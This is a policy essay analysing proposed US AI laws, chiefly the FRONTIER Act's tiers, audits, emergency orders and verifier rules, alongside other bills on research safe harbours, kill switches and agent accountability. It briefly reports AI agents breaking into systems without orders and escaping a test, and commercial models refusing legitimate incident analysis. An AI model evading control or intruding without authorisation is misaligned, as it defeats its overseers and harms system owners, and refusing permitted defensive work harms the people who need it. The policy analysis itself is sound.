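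### The FRONTIER Act's audits and reports

The bill starts with a compute threshold and adds duties as companies grow. Companies in each tier also have the duties listed for the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
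| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

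A company that trains frontier models but sells almost nothing stays in the lowest tier, however much it spends. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. As developers learn to train models with less computation, models as capable as today's could therefore fall below the threshold, and their developers would have no obligations under the bill.

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weak standard for a valuable product. If a model has $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, it passes because the expected harm is only $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had refused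 to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm. A better standard would compare the cost of each safeguard with the harm it prevents, like the test for restrictions based on Anderljung and Hazell's work.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written reasons and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.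 Anyone who deliberately violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a considerable improvement on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which ran until further notice and came without published evidence. Under the bill, the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But no court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a model for more than twice as long as the June order lasted before a judge examined the evidence. The bill also makes this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might avoid the procedure by giving the same reason.

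The "imminent" requirement may also be easier to meet than it seems. The definition covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition could include a disaster that is years away if the risk of it exists now. By contrast, Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses well before a catastrophe is imminent.

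Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But the sponsors are still rewriting the section on state law. The original would displace closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill, as summarized in November, would let stricter state laws survive, but that its text had not appeared by the end of that month. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has resisted anything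 that could hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### Verified customers

Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers for their most capable hacking models. A law could require such vetting for a short list of functions, such as writing working exploits or redesigning a pathogen, and leave everything else open to the public. Voluntary draft guidance from NIST takes a similar approach to hacking. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, the draft suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" access to vulnerability-finding abilities before other users. None of the ten state bills in that review sets rules on who may use a model.

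Verification works best for people with an employer who can vouch for them, so it may exclude independent researchers who find security flaws. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish their criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, which voluntary programmes need not do. Verification could not screen out every criminal, since some work in cybersecurity, like the two men sentenced for ransomware attacks in April 2026. But applicants would have to give their names, so a developer could help the police find those who misused a dangerous function.

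### Safe harbours for researchers

State AI laws can hinder security researchers without regulating them. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Michigan's bill counts an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the computer's owner gave permission. A developer that must reduce this risk has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. According to the review, this effect is an inference, and developers refused such requests before the bills existed. Such refusals can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

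Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack better. It covers access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", but only if the intruder damages data or a system or makes either one harder to use. A test the owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack. The definition applies the CFAA's central idea, authorization, to a duty on developers. However, an agent that copied a hospital's records without altering them would seem to fall outside the definition.

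A definition narrows the risks that a developer must plan for, but the developer may still treat an honest tester as a criminal. The review proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that the bill does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the researcher has permission to test. Developers could still refuse to serve such researchers, but they would have one less excuse for doing so. The FRONTIER Act has no such sentence and leaves "cyberattack" undefined.

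### Four cases

The best combination depends on the harm. The table puts the same four questions to four cases, and some of its answers are judgements.

| Question | AI-written fraud | Intrusion by an unskilled criminal | Help with a biological weapon | Intrusion that nobody ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state find and deter the offender? | Sometimes; many are abroad | Sometimes; beginners make mistakes | Often not; some attackers accept any punishment | It can find the company, which may have intended nothing |
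| Can anyone repair the harm? | Partly; banks can return some money | Partly; leaked records stay leaked | No | It depends what the agent reached |
| Is there a narrow restriction? | No | Partly | Yes, for the most dangerous functions | Yes, on how companies run tests |
| How soon will an open-weight model match the capability? | It already has | It already has for easy exploits; perhaps months for hard ones | Uncertain | Perhaps months |

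Fraud is the easiest case for conduct law, because filters cannot reliably identify a fraudulent email and criminals can already write one with a model on their own computers. Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that existing law, with modest changes, can handle uses of AI that only intensify a familiar problem, such as making convincing fake videos. A bank's fraud investigator may still want developers to keep records of what customers do, because careless criminals will use the most convenient model. Someone who cares more about privacy could reasonably reply that this means storing millions of innocent conversations to catch people who could easily switch models.

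People are likely to disagree most about unskilled intruders. A developer could let everyone ask for help fixing code and verify only those who want working exploits. This would inconvenience some testers and keep the hardest attacks from beginners until an open-weight model could provide the same help. The value of that delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. If most hospitals installed patches within a month, a six-month delay would be very valuable, but if they took a year, many would still be exposed when the restriction stopped working. Frazier puts AI-driven cyberattacks among the new threats that justify special controls, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on defence. Even if they agreed about every feature of the model, they could still disagree about how quickly hospitals would install patches.

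They might also disagree about the baseline. Anthropic defended itself in June by showing that other models could produce the same exploit. Under the FRONTIER Act, this defence might fail, because the bill excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. The rule prevents a series of developers from each pointing to the last one's product. It could also make a company responsible for abilities that anyone can download. (Another clause refers simply to assistance that is "not publicly available", so the drafters may not have settled the question.)

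The case for restricting capabilities is strongest for biological weapons, because punishment comes too late to prevent permanent harm and the few laboratories that need the most dangerous functions are relatively easy to verify. Frazier proposes supervised access to biological design tools, but he would include any system that can predict how proteins fold. That is far too broad, because researchers use such predictions for ordinary medical work. A narrower list could cover changes that make a pathogen more contagious or help it escape a vaccine. The main disagreement is about whether to restrict the model itself. Those who think laboratory skill and materials are the real obstacles would rely on measures such as DNA screening, which still work after an open-weight model is released. Others would restrict the model as well, because either safeguard might fail.

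When AI agents break into systems without orders, the state knows whom to hold responsible but may have no crime to charge. The AI Agent Accountability Act would fill this gap by punishing developers that fail to take reasonable precautions. A rule on testing could apply before any break-in, since an inspector can check whether a test is properly isolated. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, apparently even if it happened during a test and harmed nobody. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. It would therefore probably not have covered the accident that preceded it by days, in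 which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of an unreleased model. Whether people prefer rules on testing to liability will depend on whether they trust inspectors to understand a company's tests.

### Choosing one's own auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay the people who check them. The bill forbids an annual auditor and its client to have a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so losing one client would hurt an auditor badly.

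Licensed verifiers face more discipline. They send their reports to the government at the same time as to the developer, and they can lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. Fathom says this makes them accountable for what happens in the real world. Yet the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Losing their licence would therefore be the main penalty for careless work. A simple improvement would be for the government to assign verifiers to developers and charge the developers for the cost.

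Large firms could also capture the standards. The bill requires developers to base their safety frameworks partly on "widely-accepted" industry practices, and a handful of companies will largely decide what those are. Even independent auditors may not understand the models they audit. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

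### Small developers and open-weight models

Frazier warns that broad AI rules favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against most laws, because no company has to hire an auditor until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. For a company at that threshold, an audit costing $5 million a year would be about 1.5% of average annual AI spending. The greater danger to small firms may be an unintended effect of the bill's wording, which counts a model's original training together with later fine-tuning. A start-up that adapts a large open-weight model might therefore be classed as a frontier developer and face penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to report.

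Open-weight models are a problem for every design in this section. Ball concedes that their developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, so it would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model. Foreign developers would be hard to punish even if the bill applied to them.

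Reports on frontier models could still help once equivalent models are free to download. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, and he sees oversight of the frontier as a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do. If a report showed that a new model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, the manufacturer would have time to repair it, even if nobody could keep the capability from criminals for long.
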